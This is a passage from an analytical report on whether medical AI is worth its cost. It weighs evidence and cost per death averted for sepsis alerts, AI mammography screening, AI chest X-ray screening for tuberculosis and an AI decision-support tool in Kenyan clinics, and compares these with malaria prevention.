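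The alert is still good value in most of the table. If each survivor gains 5 QALYs, a cost of $100,000 per death averted is $20,000 per QALY. A hospital that copied Tampa General and kept a nurse on the programme around the clock would need about five more full-time nurses, at perhaps $600,000 a year. With a 90% response rate, the cost per death averted would be $100,000 to $200,000, which many American payers would accept. Strata reports that direct costs at Tampa General fell by $1,152 per sepsis case. That saving would more than cover the whole programme, but milder cases could also have lowered the average cost.

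An alert is cheap enough to be worth buying even if it saves only two or three people a year. The bigger risk is that it saves nobody. A hospital could test whether it saves anyone by first switching it on in randomly chosen wards.

### False alarms and unneeded antibiotics

In the example hospital, the software correctly flags 400 patients a year. If one alert in three is correct, as with TREWS, staff also face about 800 false alarms. If only 12% are correct, as in Michigan, they face about 2,900. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take about 130 hours in the first case and 490 in the second. The wages would matter less than the effects on care, because nurses would spend those hours away from other patients and each false alarm makes staff more likely to ignore the next alert.

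COMPOSER shows that a hospital can keep the burden of alerts low. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month and closed only 6% without giving a response. Some false alarms are also useful. Patel and colleagues found that many patients their screen flagged were getting worse for reasons other than sepsis.

Doctors under pressure to treat within an hour may give antibiotics to people who don't need them, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Boussina and colleagues did not measure the effect of alerts on patients who turned out not to have sepsis. If doctors treated a tenth of the 2,900 false alarms, 290 people would get unneeded antibiotics. About one in 36 of them would have to die from the antibiotics to cancel out 8 deaths averted. That is very unlikely, although this doesn't count future patients with resistant infections. Tampa General tries to limit the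 harm by having pharmacists review patients on powerful antibiotics after three days.

### Protocols, bedside scores and nurses

A hospital can look for sepsis without AI, as the Saudi wards did. Nurses can work out the National Early Warning Score by hand from measurements they already take. In Edelson's comparison, it ranked deteriorating patients slightly better than Epic's general index. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, the score did about as well as a new model designed for family doctors' patients. But the Thai software clearly beat three simple scores. A hospital that already uses a simple score, or an older automatic alert, should count only the extra patients that AI would find.

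Since 2013 New York State has required hospitals to follow protocols for recognising and treating sepsis and to report their results. In 2019 Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared New York with four other states and found that its sepsis mortality was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of about 12%. USA Health, a hospital system in Alabama, reports 16.5% lower sepsis mortality after it updated its standard orders, made first doses of antibiotics urgent and let nurses raise the alarm. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes another group of hospitals, where nurses at a remote centre handle the alerts and 5.29% of patients died, compared with an expected 7.75%.

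The next table applies each reported effect to the example hospital.

| Measure | Reported fall in deaths | Deaths averted a year | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | 17% | 20 | A forecast from earlier years |
| Standard orders and urgent antibiotics | 16.5% | 20 | Earlier years |
| Remote nurses | 32% | 38 | Expected deaths |
| New York's rules | About 12% | 15 | Four other states |
| One fewer patient per nurse | About 10% | 11 | Other hospitals |

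New York's result is the most convincing, because comparison with other states shows how much mortality was falling anyway. The first three rows share the weaknesses of Tampa General's claim to varying degrees, so they can't show that remote nurses are better than AI. But hospitals do report falls in mortality as large as COMPOSER's after changes that need no machine learning. Updating standard orders costs little, and an alert works better where staff have a clear protocol to follow, so it makes sense to write the protocol first.

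The last row comes from research by Karen Lasater and colleagues in New York hospitals, where each additional patient per nurse was associated with 12% higher odds of death from sepsis. Well-staffed hospitals may also be better in other ways, which is also a problem in the TREWS study. If the example hospital has 300 patients at a time and moves from five patients per nurse to four, it needs 15 more nurses on duty at any time, which means hiring about 75 full-time nurses. At $120,000 each, that is $9 million a year, or about $800,000 per sepsis death averted. But those nurses would also care for other patients, so only part of the cost should be counted against sepsis.

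Software could also end up replacing nurses. In December 2026, nurses from HCA-owned hospitals planned a protest in Tampa against the company's use of a Palantir app, which they say is meant to cut staffing, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). If an alert cut sepsis deaths in the example hospital by 17%, but managers then gave each nurse one more patient, then by Lasater's figure the extra deaths would offset about half of the 20 lives saved.

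## AI reading of mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram every one to three years, to look for cancers while they are small and easier to treat. In the UK and much of Europe, two trained readers independently examine each woman's images, a practice called *double reading*. If they disagree, another reader or a panel decides. Most American clinics use a single reader. Many countries are short of radiologists, so software that does some of the reading could be useful even if it finds no more cancers than people do.

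Supporters also hope AI reading will prevent deaths. Lucy Chappell, chief scientific adviser at England's health department, said such tools "can potentially save lives", according to Healthcare Management's *AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. So far the evidence is mainly about the number of cancers detected, which is a surrogate outcome for deaths.

### Why finding more cancers may not prevent deaths

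Screening itself seems to save lives. An independent UK panel reviewed the old randomised trials and estimated that screening cuts breast cancer deaths by about 20% (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%), which means about 1,300 deaths prevented a year in the UK (Marmot (2013)). But *Screening Reduces Breast Cancer Deaths, at the Cost of Overdiagnosis* reports that about 4,000 women a year in the UK are also treated for a cancer that would never have caused them problems. Finding such a cancer is called *overdiagnosis*.

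Many overdiagnosed cancers are probably cases of *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Some cases never become invasive, but doctors can't reliably tell which, so they treat most of them.

Finding a dangerous cancer earlier also does not save a life if treatment would have worked just as well later, or if the cancer has already spread. When the Netherlands extended screening to women aged 70 to 75, diagnoses of early-stage cancer rose sharply but diagnoses of advanced cancer did not fall much, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Forget breast screening for women 70 and older, Dutch say*.

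An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram but before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive and deadlier than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. The number of interval cancers is still a surrogate for deaths, but a better one than the number of cancers detected. Overdiagnosed cancers never cause symptoms, so finding more of them does not reduce the number of interval cancers.

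### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved *computer-aided detection* (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check, based on tests on stored images. In 2001, about 10% of US mammography clinics had it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and many private insurers paid for it too. By 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

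Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied seven clinics that installed computer-aided detection (CAD). For every 1,000 mammograms, the number of women called back for more tests rose from 101 to 132, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6. Cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. The clinics had only 156 cancer patients after installing CAD, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes another study, in which CAD helped single readers catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls.

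Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a much larger sample of over 600,000 digital mammograms, read with or without computer-aided detection (CAD). Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. By then, CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, tested CAD as a replacement for the second reader. One reader with CAD caught 87.2% of the cancers, and two readers caught 87.7%. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%. CAD could therefore nearly replace the second reader in England, even though it had added little to a single reader in the United States.

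### Sweden's randomised trial

Modern AI learns from large numbers of mammograms and is much more accurate than CAD. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that ran from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with higher scores, but radiologists were told to finish their own reading before looking at the marks.

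| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Invasive cancers found | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers found | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. False alarms hardly rose, partly because radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in the top 1% of risk.

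Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. But radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. Detection of low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase.

The interval-cancer results followed in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University announced this as "Fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers did achieve their aim of showing that AI would not raise interval cancers by 20% or more.

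The trial was sized to compare interval cancers, not to measure deaths. A trial that could detect a difference in deaths would have to be far larger.

Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so unless the difference is due to chance, about 65 women in the control group probably had an undetected cancer. Some of these would be found at the next screening or later, and others might never have caused symptoms. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, but that calculation counts every overdiagnosed cancer as a success.

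### From cancers to deaths

The next table shows the Swedish results converted into deaths averted per million women screened. The conversion relies on a guess that finding a cancer earlier saves one woman in ten.

| Measure used | Change with AI, per million women | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 1,420 more | 142 |
| Interval cancers | 210 fewer | 21 |
| Interval cancers, best case | 620 fewer | 62 |
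| Interval cancers, worst case | 320 more | −32 |

The estimate of deaths averted is almost seven times as high when based on cancers found as when based on interval cancers. The true number may lie between the two, because some of the extra cancers would have become dangerous after the two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are also deadlier than average, so preventing ten of them may save more than one life. But even if it saved two, the second row would show only 42 deaths averted. At 21 deaths averted per million mammograms, reaching Deloitte's figure of up to 16,000 lives saved a year would take about 760 million mammograms a year, which is more than the EU's population.

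MASAI also tested one AI product with one make of X-ray machine, in a country where radiologists recall only about 2% of women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies from elsewhere in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%.

### Newer trials

England's EDITH trial may show how well AI works when the products and patients are different. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun. About 30 screening centres will compare double reading with two uses of AI. In one, AI replaces the second reader, and in the other it determines how many people read each image,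 as in Sweden.

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists cancers detected and women recalled as the main outcomes. Researchers will count interval cancers later, but the entry does not list deaths as an outcome. Even this trial would probably be too small to detect an effect on deaths. Each group will have about 220,000 women, so at 21 deaths averted per million, AI would prevent about five. Several hundred women in each group will probably die of breast cancer over the following decade, and chance alone could make the two groups differ by several dozen deaths.

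A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI used AI to pick out women who had clear mammograms but seemed to be at high risk, and some of them then had an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among high-risk women who had no scan. This is a large effect on a useful surrogate outcome, but the MRI scans detected the cancers, so any audit should include the cost of the scans.

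### Adding AI to one reader or replacing one of two

In *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, Andersen, Kunst and Richman modelled American women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They compared digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture, with and without AI. For every 1,000 women over a lifetime, adding AI prevented 0.13 breast cancer deaths and 49 false alarms. It gained 3.09 QALYs and cost an extra $936,430, or about $303,000 per QALY. At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, AI was not cost-effective in 98% of simulations.

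The cost per death averted is about $7.2 million, which would pass the test US transport officials use, since they value a statistical life at roughly $13 million. The model's gain works out at 24 QALYs for each death averted. The averted deaths don't account for all of that gain, and part of it probably comes from sparing women false alarms and advanced disease.

AuntMinnie's *Study finds AI not cost-effective for breast cancer screening* reports that no price would make AI cost-effective at $100,000 per QALY. Even at a fee of $5, it met that threshold in only 36% of simulations. The health gain is worth $309,000 at that threshold, or about $17 per mammogram if each woman has 18. But the model also predicts 21% more diagnoses of DCIS, which is expensive to treat.

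AI compares more favourably in a British model because it replaces a person. In *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*, Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo assumed that a human reading costs £5.90 and an AI reading £4.72. For 100,000 women followed for life, replacing the second reader saved about £489,000 but lost 11 QALYs, because AI missed slightly more cancers. At £20,000 per QALY, the lost health is worth £220,000, which leaves a net benefit of about £270,000. The differences are so small that AI had only a 54% chance of being the better choice.

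The next table applies the British prices to three ways of using AI. It covers only the cost of reading.

| Use of AI | Reading cost per woman before | After | Highest fee at which reading costs do not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader | £11.80 | £10.62 | £5.90 |
| Sorts images as in MASAI | £12.24 | £11.53 | £5.43 |
| Added to a single reader | £5.90 | £10.62 | None |

A fee of £6 would turn both savings into losses. In the last row, AI replaces no one's work, so only better health can justify its fee. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues put the highest worthwhile fee for replacing the second reader at £5.50, a little below the table's figure, because they also count the lost health. If the clinic would otherwise have to hire temporary readers at £10.30 per reading, AI could be worth more. But when the researchers tested a less accurate version of the software, it was not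 worth using even for free.

The saving in the second row is only 71p per woman, and treating the additional cancers could easily cost more than that. If each cancer cost an assumed £10,000 to treat, the extra cost would be about £14 per woman screened. Earlier treatment might save some of that money later, but not for overdiagnosed cancers.

AI can also set how often each woman has a mammogram. *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening* (Hill, Roadevin and colleagues, 2024) models a UK programme that screens women at the highest risk every year and those at the lowest risk every six years. Compared with screening everyone every three years, the modelled programme saved £61 per woman and prevented 834 deaths among 174,523 women, with about 30% fewer mammograms. The 834 looks much too high. Marmot's panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20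 years prevents 43 deaths, or about 750 in a group this size. Changing the timetable would therefore have to prevent more additional deaths than the panel attributes to the whole existing programme. One possible reason for the high figure is that women in the model survive longer if screening finds their cancer, and some of that apparent advantage comes from overdiagnosis.

### Women who do not attend

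AI can read mammograms only from women who attend screening. Roadevin and Hill (2025) report in *AI Interventions in Cancer Screening* that attendance at UK breast screening fell from 74.9% in 2018 to 66.4% in 2023. They argue that spending on AI does not reach women who don't attend, who are often poorer and have the worst cancer outcomes. They cite a review of randomised trials in which all ten measures for raising attendance worked, and complain that the National Health Service has not introduced them nationally.

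The UK screens roughly two million women a year, so 1,300 deaths prevented is about 0.65 per 1,000 women screened. If the programme invites a million women and 66.4% attend, using AI to read their mammograms would avert about 14 deaths, based on the interval-cancer estimate. Raising attendance back to 74.9% would bring in 85,000 more women and avert about 55 deaths.

No single measure is likely to achieve all of that. In a randomised trial in London, Robert Kerrison and colleagues (2015) found that a text-message reminder raised attendance at a first screening from 59.1% to 64.4%. Many clinics now send reminders anyway, and women who ignore them may need something more, such as a mobile screening unit closer to home.

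The cost per death averted depends mainly on how much it costs to persuade each additional woman to attend screening. Hill and colleagues put the cost of a mammogram at £54 and of follow-up tests at £485. If 4% of women need those tests, screening one more woman costs about £74. In the next table, the costs of texts and mobile units are assumptions.

| Measure | Cost per additional woman screened | Cost per death averted |
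|---|---|---|
| Texts at 10p each, with the London result | £76 | £116,000 |
| Mobile unit at £100 per additional woman | £174 | £267,000 |
| Mobile unit at £300 per additional woman | £374 | £575,000 |

If each death averted gained 10 QALYs, the texts would cost about £12,000 per QALY and the more expensive mobile unit about £58,000, so outreach is not always good value. These figures exclude the cost of treating cancers, including about three overdiagnosed ones for every death averted. But women who don't attend screening tend to have their cancers diagnosed late, so they may benefit more than the average woman.

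A health service can use AI and also fund outreach, and Roadevin and Hill want the money saved by AI to pay for that outreach. Replacing the second reader with AI for 664,000 women would save only about £780,000 in reading costs, enough to screen 4,500 more women with the cheaper mobile unit and prevent about three deaths. The time saved may be worth more than the money. Radiologists who do 44% fewer readings could easily read mammograms for 13% more women, although the clinics would still need staff to take the X-rays.

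### Could doctors lose their skills?

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. There is little direct evidence of this in mammography, but a Polish study suggests that it can happen in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that randomised trials have found benefits from AI in both fields.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the clinics adopted it and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

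The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so something else may have caused the drop in detection. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have hurried. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the software. AI normally increases detection, so loss of skill probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The study also covered just 19 doctors, all experienced, and adenoma detection is also a surrogate outcome.

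If radiologists lost skill to the same extent, software failures would do little harm. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which at normal rates would include about two cancers. Radiologists who detected a fifth fewer cancers would, on average, miss less than one more of these. Because most women in the AI group had only one human reader, the greater danger is that radiologists would stop noticing cancers that the software misses. Radiologists in Sweden had to finish their own reading before seeing the software's marks, which may help prevent this, although they could already see the risk score.

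## AI in clinics with few doctors

European breast screening programmes already pay two trained people to read each mammogram, so AI can help only by finding cancers they miss or saving part of their wages. But many clinics in Africa and South Asia have no radiologist. India has about one radiologist for every 100,000 people, according to Raval, Parmar and colleagues (2025) in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools*.

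Suppose radiologists find 87 of every 100 cases of a disease on X-rays and AI finds 90. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray, AI finds three more cases. In a district where the only radiologist has time for a fifth of the patients, about 17 of every 100 cases are found, and having AI read every X-ray would find about 73 more. Even a program that found only 80 would add about 63. The same software can therefore be good value in a poor country even if it isn't in a rich one.

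### No specialist does not mean no alternative

A clinic without a radiologist can still ask patients about their symptoms. In 2022, mobile teams in north-east Nigeria screened 5,297 people for tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. They asked everyone about symptoms and offered a portable chest X-ray, which an AI program called qXR scored from 0 to 1. They asked anyone with a symptom or a score of at least 0.30 for sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) and tested it with Xpert, a machine that detects the bacteria's DNA. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (Garg, John and colleagues, 2025) calculates what several simpler rules would have found and cost.

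| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | TB cases found | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough for two weeks or more | 394 | 34 | $40,740 | $1,198 |
| Any symptom | 906 | 77 | $48,939 | $636 |
| AI score of 0.30 or more | 738 | 81 | $61,424 | $758 |
| AI score or any symptom | 1,021 | 85 | $65,704 | $773 |

AI finds 47 more cases than asking about a long cough does, at about $440 per extra case. It finds four more than asking about any symptom, at about $3,100 each. The choice of comparator changes the cost of an extra case sevenfold, even though the AI and the patients are the same.

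Symptom questions may look better in the table than they would elsewhere, because only 10% of the people with TB in these camps had no symptoms. Garg and colleagues estimate that AI would match the cost per case of symptom questions if that share were about 30%. The table may also understate how much TB symptom questions can find, because the teams tested only 29% of the people who reported a symptom, compared with 96% of those whom the AI flagged. Testing more of the people with symptoms would have cost more but might have found more TB.

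### A randomised trial in Malawi

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) tested AI reading of chest X-rays at a busy clinic in Blantyre that had nurses and clinical officers but no physicians. A computer randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to three groups. The first got the clinic's usual care. The second got usual care plus an HIV test and help starting HIV treatment, because HIV makes TB more likely and more dangerous. The third got the HIV service and a chest X-ray read by CAD4TB, an AI program that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. Patients whose X-rays scored 45 or more had an Xpert test.

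| Over 56 days | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and AI X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median wait for treatment | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| TB still undetected at the end | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Died | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra cost per patient | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |
| Cost per QALY, compared with usual care | – | $901 | $4,620 |

Patients in the AI group started TB treatment almost three times as fast as those given usual care, though the confidence interval only just excludes no difference. The difference between the AI group and the group given HIV testing alone could easily be due to chance. Too few patients died to show whether the AI affected mortality.

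Malawi had no official cost-effectiveness threshold, so the researchers tried three, of $400, $800 and $1,200 per QALY. HIV testing had an 84% chance of being cost-effective at $1,200, while the package with AI had no chance at any of the three. Cutting the price of an X-ray from $10.98 to $5 lowered the package's ICER only to about $3,600. Even that figure understates the AI's cost per QALY, because the package includes the benefits of HIV testing. Adding the X-ray to HIV testing cost $16.34 more per patient and, on the published figures, gained about 0.0003 QALYs, or roughly $48,000 per QALY.

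These results cover only 56 days, however, and most of the benefit of surviving TB comes later.

### From a positive scan to a life saved

An X-ray can't prove that someone has TB, so a positive scan helps only if the patient then has a sputum test, starts treatment and survives because of it. In Malawi, most patients who needed each of the early steps got it. Of the 497 patients in the AI group, 448 had an X-ray, 305 scored above the threshold and 279 of those had a sputum test. Twelve had TB, and all 12 started treatment.

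The trouble was that few patients had TB. Based on an earlier study, the researchers had expected 17% of patients to start TB treatment, but only 1.1% did with usual care. They suspect that HIV treatment and other public health work had already reduced TB in the city. The AI also flagged two-thirds of the people it screened, so it did little to limit the number of sputum tests, which were the main cost.

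Survival is the hardest outcome to measure, because some people the AI finds would have returned to the clinic a few weeks later, and others would have recovered without treatment. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* describes a Philippine model in which AI X-rays find 1,197 more cases and avert 55 deaths over ten years, or about one death for every 22 extra cases.

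The same ratio gives a rough long-term estimate for Malawi. Adding AI X-rays to HIV testing led about 14 more people per 1,000 patients to start TB treatment, at a cost of $1,170 each. If one in 22 of them would otherwise have died, each death averted cost about $26,000. At 20 QALYs per death averted, that is $1,300 per QALY, close to the researchers' highest threshold. Counting long-term benefits therefore changes the result from clearly poor value to borderline, provided the 14 extra patients were not due to chance.

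AI is clearly better value where it replaces something expensive. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* describes a model of patients with TB symptoms in Pakistan. In the model, using AI to decide who needed an Xpert test cut costs by 37% compared with testing everyone, and slightly improved health results.

In ICTworks' *AI4Health* (2024), Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer at the health non-profit PATH, criticises health programmes for buying TB software without asking whether the money could help more patients if spent elsewhere. He cites a later trial by the Malawi team in hospital patients with HIV, where the differences in treatment came from a new urine test rather than the AI.

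### How much India could pay per reading

Raval and colleagues compared two AI programs, qXR and Genki, with radiologists in Indian public clinics. A radiologist's reading cost 100 rupees ($1.21), while qXR cost 30 rupees and Genki 22. The researchers calculated that a health system should pay at most 410 rupees ($5) per case read by qXR and 35 rupees (about 40 cents) per case read by Genki.

It is hard to see why one program should be worth 12 times as much as the other, since in the pooled studies both caught about 90% of TB cases and correctly cleared about two-thirds of people without TB. Genki was the cheapest way to read an X-ray, yet in the model it costs more overall than radiologists. This is probably because the model's cost inputs grow with the number of patients, and Genki had read 93,486 X-rays while the radiologists had read 2,731.

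A simpler limit is the 100 rupees that a radiologist's reading costs. If AI is equally accurate, it saves money when its reading costs less than that in total. A higher price would be justified only if AI had some other benefit, such as fewer false alarms. One study tested qXR and radiologists on the same X-rays, the only study to do so. When both caught 95.5% of cases, qXR correctly cleared 48.7% of people without TB and radiologists cleared 42.2%. That means 65 fewer unnecessary sputum tests per 1,000 people without TB. At the $11.33 that a test cartridge cost in Nigeria, this saves about 74 cents a person, more than twice the price of the AI reading.

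All these limits assume the clinic would otherwise pay a radiologist. Where there isn't one, AI saves no wages, and a fair price depends on how many more people get treatment and survive. Raval and colleagues measured the number of cases interpreted, not treatment or survival.

### Cheap software, expensive screening

The Nigerian camps show that the price of software may matter little. The AI licence cost $9,000 a year, or about $5,100 for the period of the camps, less than a dollar per person screened. The next table uses the 81 cases that the AI score alone would have found. It assumes that all 81 people start treatment at $250 each and that one death is averted for every 22 cases, or 3.7 deaths in all.

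| Costs counted | Total | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| AI licence only | $5,100 | $1,400 |
| All screening and testing | $61,400 | $16,600 |
| Screening, testing and treatment | $81,700 | $22,000 |

A promoter who counted only the software could advertise a life saved for $1,400. The full cost is about $22,000, because the camps also need staff, transport, an X-ray machine, sputum tests and drugs. Unitaid and CHAI, two global health organisations, have negotiated cuts of up to 65% in the price of similar software. A cut of that size would lower the full cost by about $900, and even free software would leave it above $20,000.

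The Philippine model gives a similar figure. In the model, AI screening costs an extra 76.8 million pesos and averts 55 deaths, or about $25,000 per death averted at recent exchange rates. That was 9% cheaper than using human readers.

For a team that already asks about symptoms, the relevant cost is higher. Adding AI X-rays to the questions finds eight more cases for $16,765, or about $52,000 per death averted with treatment included. TB screening can cost nearly as much without AI. *Tuberculosis screening costs and cost-effectiveness in high-risk groups* reports that asking people with HIV in South Africa about symptoms and then using Xpert cost $48,542 per death averted.

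The ratio of 22 cases to one death is the weakest number in the calculation. Untreated TB is often fatal, and people in a remote community may have no other chance of a diagnosis. If one in five TB diagnoses saved a life, the cost per death averted would fall to about $5,000. Early treatment also stops people from infecting others, which could add to the benefit.

### Advice from a language model in Kenya

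In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most patients in primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on.

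Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at Penda, which randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the AI tool. Doctors who didn't know which visits had used AI reviewed a sample of the notes. They judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

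From this, Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool could prevent treatment errors in 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. But the reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote rather than in what they did. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients. Even if the difference is real, it amounts to about 2,000 people a year, far fewer than 29,000.

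*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomised trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The trial began in April 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
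| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Went into hospital or died | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The notes were again better, and experts were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians used malaria drugs, prescribed antibiotics for fever, or treated high blood pressure. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

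Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician, Njeri, who says the tool helped her catch a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. She may well be right, but a tool can help one child a great deal and still make little difference to the average patient, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover anyway.

The main limit was probably how often clinicians followed the advice, rather than its quality. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month. The larger fall came after Penda improved the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Models newer than GPT-4o may give better advice, but clinicians would still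 have to act on it.

The AI itself cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. At that price, even a tiny effect on deaths would be good value. Six of the trial's patients died, or about one in 1,600. If AI Consult prevented a tenth of such deaths (a guess), it would prevent one death per 16,000 visits, for $650 in model fees. If coaching and technical support added 50 cents a visit, each death prevented would cost about $8,700. The researchers estimate that measuring a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

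### A thousandfold range

*AI for Health*, a review by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, covers 258 organisations that use AI in health care or say they do. The researchers built rough cost-effectiveness models for some of them, and the results differed by a factor of more than a thousand. They did not publish each organisation's figures because the models were so uncertain.

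Some of that range must reflect real differences, since a tool that helps treat a deadly disease in a poor country can do far more good per dollar than a fitness app in a rich one. But guesswork can also produce a wide range. If a model multiplies four numbers and each could plausibly vary sixfold, the result can vary by a factor of 1,296. A donor who picks the organisation with the best estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

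Rethink Priorities found that AI often did more good by increasing the number of patients a clinic could serve than by making diagnoses more accurate. This works only if staff time limits how many patients the clinic can serve. Faster X-ray readings won't help if the clinic has run out of sputum tests or TB drugs.

The review also did not separate the effect of AI from the rest of each programme, which often included new equipment, training and changes in routine. If a van with an X-ray machine brings screening to a village for the first time, the van may account for most of the benefit.

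### What the same money could do

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that preventing malaria saves a child's life for about $5,000 on average, according to Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955*. The main methods are preventive drugs and insecticide-treated bed nets. A net is cheap, like an AI reading, but averting one death takes many nets. GiveWell expected a $7.2 million grant in 2020 to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, which works out to $4.50 per net and about 940 nets per life.

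| Use of $1 million | Cost per death averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention | $5,000 | 200 |
| AI X-ray camps, compared with no screening | $22,000 | 45 |
| AI X-rays added to symptom questions | $52,000 | 19 |

GiveWell's figures are also estimates from models, but the evidence behind them is much stronger than the single ratio behind the TB figures. Malaria prevention also mainly saves young children, so counting QALYs would probably widen the gap. There is still room to spend more on it. GiveWell (2026) believes that cuts in foreign aid may have left more people without nets, and Coefficient Giving, the funder that commissioned the Rethink Priorities review, describes a grant for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. (Whether money for AI could really go to nets instead is a separate matter.)

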